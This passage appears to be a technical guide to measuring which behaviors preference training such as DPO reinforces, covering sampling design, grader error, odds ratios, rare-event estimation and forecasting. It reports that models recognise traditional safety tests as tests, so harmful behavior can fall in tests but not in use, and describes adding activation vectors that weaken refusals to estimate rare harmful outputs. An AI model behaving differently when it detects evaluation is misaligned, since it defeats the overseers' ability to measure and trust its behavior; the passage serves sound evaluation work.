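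The way developers collect pairs can nevertheless link a log-ratio contrast between responses directly to the log-odds of success. Suppose they sample from the starting model until each prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, then train with DPO on whole responses. At the first step, every pair has the same push, β/2, so the average gradient for a prompt is (β/2)·(G₁ − G₀), which is β/2 times the gradient of the log-odds of success. Training therefore starts by raising these log-odds, with equal weight on easy and hard prompts.

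If developers instead draw two answers per prompt and keep the pair only when one is correct and the other wrong, they keep a fraction 2p(1−p) of the prompts. Multiplying by this fraction turns the gradient into β·∇p, so the same loss raises p itself. If they draw 16 answers and take one pair from every mixed group, a prompt at 1% yields a pair 15% of the time and a prompt at 50% almost always does, so this rule falls between the previous two. The rule for collecting pairs can therefore change the scale on which DPO starts to raise a behavior, even though the contrast stays the same. The calculation holds exactly only for the first step, because the loss then begins to push on different pairs by different amounts and the stored answers no longer represent what the model would write.

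## Measuring which behaviors were reinforced

To find out which behaviors training reinforced, a developer has to sample the model before and after training and count how often each behavior appears, because loss curves and preference pairs only show how the model scores stored responses. The answer can depend on which prompts the developer uses, how many samples they draw, and whether they compare the two rates by difference, ratio or odds ratio.

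### A procedure for one behavior

The developer needs a definition that a grader, either a person or another model, can apply to a single response. "Gives usable instructions for making a weapon" works better than "is unsafe". The definition should stay fixed once measurement begins. When a behavior is rare, the grader's mistakes can hide most of a change in its frequency. For example, if a grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, and training cuts a harmful behavior from 1 in 10,000 responses to 1 in 100,000, the share of flagged responses falls only from 0.110% to 0.101%. The behavior has become ten times rarer, but the measured drop is about 8%, so someone has to read the flagged responses to find the grader's mistakes.

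The prompts should resemble those the model will receive in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI method that takes users' conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of regenerated ones.

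Both models should answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The "before" model should be the copy from which preference training started, so that the comparison excludes the effects of earlier fine-tuning. Rates from ordinary use are a poor substitute. In the data from Williams and colleagues, the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because developers changed the system prompt.

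The next step is to group the prompts by baseline, which can create a spurious effect. Suppose a model shows a behavior half the time on every prompt, and a developer draws ten responses to each. By chance, 17% of the prompts will show the behavior at least seven times, with an average rate of 74%. If the developer calls these the high-baseline group and samples again after training, their rate will drop to about 50%, an odds ratio of 0.35, even if training changed nothing. To avoid this, the developer can use one batch of samples to form the groups and a second batch from the same model to measure the baseline.

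For each group, the developer then reports both rates, their difference, their ratio and the odds ratio, followed by any pooled figure. A count of zero makes the odds ratio zero or undefined, so Williams and colleagues add 0.5 to every count and 1 to the number of samples before computing ratios. With this correction, two counts of zero from equal samples give a ratio of 1, which reflects a lack of data and is not evidence that training had no effect.

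### One odds ratio at two baselines

Suppose training multiplies the odds of a harmful behavior by 0.1 on every prompt. The table shows the effect on two sets of prompts, one where the behavior was common and one where it was rare.

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 60% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rate after training | 13% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Difference | −47 points | −0.009 points |
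| Ratio of rates | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Odds ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harmful responses avoided per 100,000 | 47,000 | 9 |

If a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, noncollapsibility makes the pooled odds ratio 0.16, which is wrong for either set.

To estimate how much harm training prevents in use, a developer needs the differences, weighted by how often each kind of prompt occurs. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to the first set and the rest to the second, harmful responses fall from 70 to 14 per 100,000. The first set still accounts for 13 of those 14, so further work on it would prevent the most harm.

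Ratios alone can give a misleading picture of harm. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, point out that a risk ratio of 2 describes both 0.2% against 0.1% and 90% against 45%. In the ChatGPT data from Williams and colleagues, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and harassment rose from 32.0 to 70.4. Extremist content grew about eighteenfold and harassment just over twofold, but harassment accounted for twenty times as many additional responses. Which increase was worse depends on how harmful each kind of response is.

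The odds ratio is more useful for judging whether training worked in the same way on every prompt. A similar odds ratio at very different baselines fits a constant shift in log-odds, which a constant extra reward, for example, would produce. A filter that blocks nine in ten harmful responses instead multiplies the rate by 0.1. It would take the first set from 60% to 6%, an odds ratio of 0.04. It would take the second set from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, just as the shift in log-odds does. Only the high-baseline prompts can therefore separate the two explanations, and a few hundred samples are enough to tell the 13% expected from the log-odds shift from the 6% expected from the filter.

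When a behavior is already nearly perfect, it makes more sense to compare failure rates. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and training raises this to 99.9%. The refusal rate has grown by only 0.9 percentage points, or a factor of 1.009, but the failure rate has fallen by 90%, from 1% to 0.1%. The ratio of failure rates, 0.1, shows this more plainly than the odds ratio for refusing, which is about 10.

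### When a behavior never appears

Most tests would miss a behavior that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000. If a behavior has rate p, the chance of seeing no occurrences in n independent samples is (1−p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A developer who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 samples with no occurrences.

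Even 300,000 samples are likely to be enough only if the model's true rate is far below the limit. The chance of finding no occurrences is about 5% if the true rate is just under 1 in 100,000, and 74% if it is 1 in a million.

The bound also assumes that the developer knows what to look for. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 responses for kinds of misbehavior they had not anticipated. They assumed their audit would notice a new kind once it occurred ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was about 2.9 per 100,000 responses, nearly seven times the rate given by the 3/n rule.

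A developer who samples one answer to each of many prompts can measure the average rate of a behavior but learns little about any one prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this with 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

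These shares are reliable only if the judge model is very accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests through its errors alone. For Olmo, 17.9% of the requests were marked, so the judge probably errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Estimating and forecasting rare outputs

Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a rare behavior with fewer samples. The developer alters a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, samples from the copy, and weights each bad response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose half of the copy's responses are bad, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. The estimated rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the copy rarely produces some form of the behavior that the original does produce, the estimate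 will usually be too low.

Angell and colleagues made their copies by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that weakens refusals. They could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Rewording a request could change the rate enormously. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated rate of about 1 in 8 million on Llama 3.1 8B, but the worst of 25 paraphrases had a rate of 28%. Their checks used 10,000 samples per request, too few to confirm the lowest estimates. Still, a developer should test several wordings of each prompt.

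Researchers have mostly studied rarer outputs in small models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used transformers with one to four layers that always output their most likely token. They estimated how often random inputs would produce a given token, for rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and used 4.3 billion runs to establish the true rates. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that trigger the token, did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extrapolating into its tail came second, and both beat plain sampling. Extrapolation could be valuable when examples of a behavior are very hard to find, because it doesn't require finding any.

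Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true rates, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that needs no adjustment. The input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the best extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method, which approaches the rare event through a series of easier thresholds, had less bias than extrapolation, but its errors varied more between tokens. Which of these two ranked higher depended on the penalty for underestimates. For an audit of catastrophic behavior, a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice.

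*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended importance sampling to rare events in sampled text. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average across events. Each estimate used 128 samples drawn after training. With training included, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling on one family of events.

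An error of that size matters little when deciding whether a rate is nearer to one in a billion or one in 100,000, but it is too large to confirm the tenfold drop in the earlier example. A bias that affects the original and trained models equally would cancel in the ratio of the two estimates, but random errors would not.

Forecasting addresses the separate problem that users will send far more prompts than any test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the test prompts most likely to elicit the behavior. If p is the elicitation rate that one prompt in n exceeds, −log(−log p) tends to rise linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest rates in a test and extend it to larger n. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a rate of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a rate of one in 10,000, the line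 predicts about 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were correct to within a factor of ten. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation than measuring the rate of all harmful answers. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

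A low rate of bad responses on the worst prompt does not make a deployment safe. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### Why preference accuracy is not enough

Preference accuracy, the share of stored pairs that a model ranks correctly, takes less compute than any of these measurements because it requires no sampling, but it does not reliably predict what the model will write. Suppose a stored refusal has a probability of 2 × 10⁻²⁰ and a stored harmful answer 1 × 10⁻²⁰. The model ranks the pair correctly but will almost never write either text, and it could still comply with the request 90% of the time using different wording. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* therefore uses ranking accuracy to study how the algorithms work and does not recommend it as a measure of model quality.

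Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make the objection precise with two requirements for an evaluation. If two models each always write one fixed response, the score must rise with the probability that a judge prefers the first model's response. The score must also weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both requirements. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second, because it gives a pair full weight even if the model would never write either response. The proof covers only evaluations based on preferences alone, so it does not rule out measuring the rate of a separately defined behavior. That rate also weights responses by how often the model writes them.

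Wills and colleagues prove that if the DPO loss is within 0.02 of its lowest possible value, their version of preference accuracy, which counts relative changes in probability, is within 20 percentage points of the best achievable. This guarantee doesn't extend to the responses the model generates.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two log-odds measures to separate a change in preference from a loss of probability. Each prompt has two matched answers, one showing the target behavior and the other its opposite. The preference log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The "utility" log-odds are the log-odds of the sum of those probabilities, which should fall when the model becomes incoherent or ignores the task. The table applies both measures to the earlier pair, which starts at 0.1 and 0.4.

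| Probabilities after training | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.1 and 0.4) | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.15 and 0.3 | −0.69 | −0.20 |
| 0.08 and 0.16 | −0.69 | −1.15 |

Only the utility measure shows when the pair has lost much of its probability. For long answers, though, a drop in utility may only mean that the model has switched to other good wordings.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of several interventions on a Gemma and a Qwen model, including vectors added to activations and changes to weights. The preference log-odds rose roughly linearly with strength for small interventions, then flattened for larger ones, while utility peaked near zero strength and declined on either side. This supports using log-odds as a scale for small changes, but doubling a strong intervention may not double its effect. When utility falls far enough, anyone who looks only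 at outputs can miss a shift in preference because the text is incoherent. A developer should therefore record the share of coherent responses along with the rate of the behavior.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The margin rises but the behavior's rate stays flat | Training is widening gaps between responses that the model seldom writes | Log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses separately, and fresh samples |
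| The chosen response's likelihood falls | Likelihood displacement | Which responses gained, starting with the model's most likely one |
| A desired behavior gains only where its baseline was already high | The training pairs rarely showed it on other prompts, or the loss gave those prompts little weight | The odds ratio in the low-baseline group |
| The pooled odds ratio shrinks toward 1 while the group ones hold | Noncollapsibility, as baselines become more spread out | The range of baselines in the test set |
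| A harmful behavior falls in tests but not in use | The model recognizes tests, or the test prompts are unrepresentative | New replies to real conversations |

Some of these signs can be false alarms. Displacement can be benign, and gains that seem confined to high baselines may come from comparing differences in probability, since the same odds ratio adds far fewer percentage points to a baseline of 1% than to one of 50%. If the odds ratio is about the same in the low-baseline group, training worked equally well there. An odds ratio near 1 means the effect is missing there, provided the developer drew enough samples to see the behavior.
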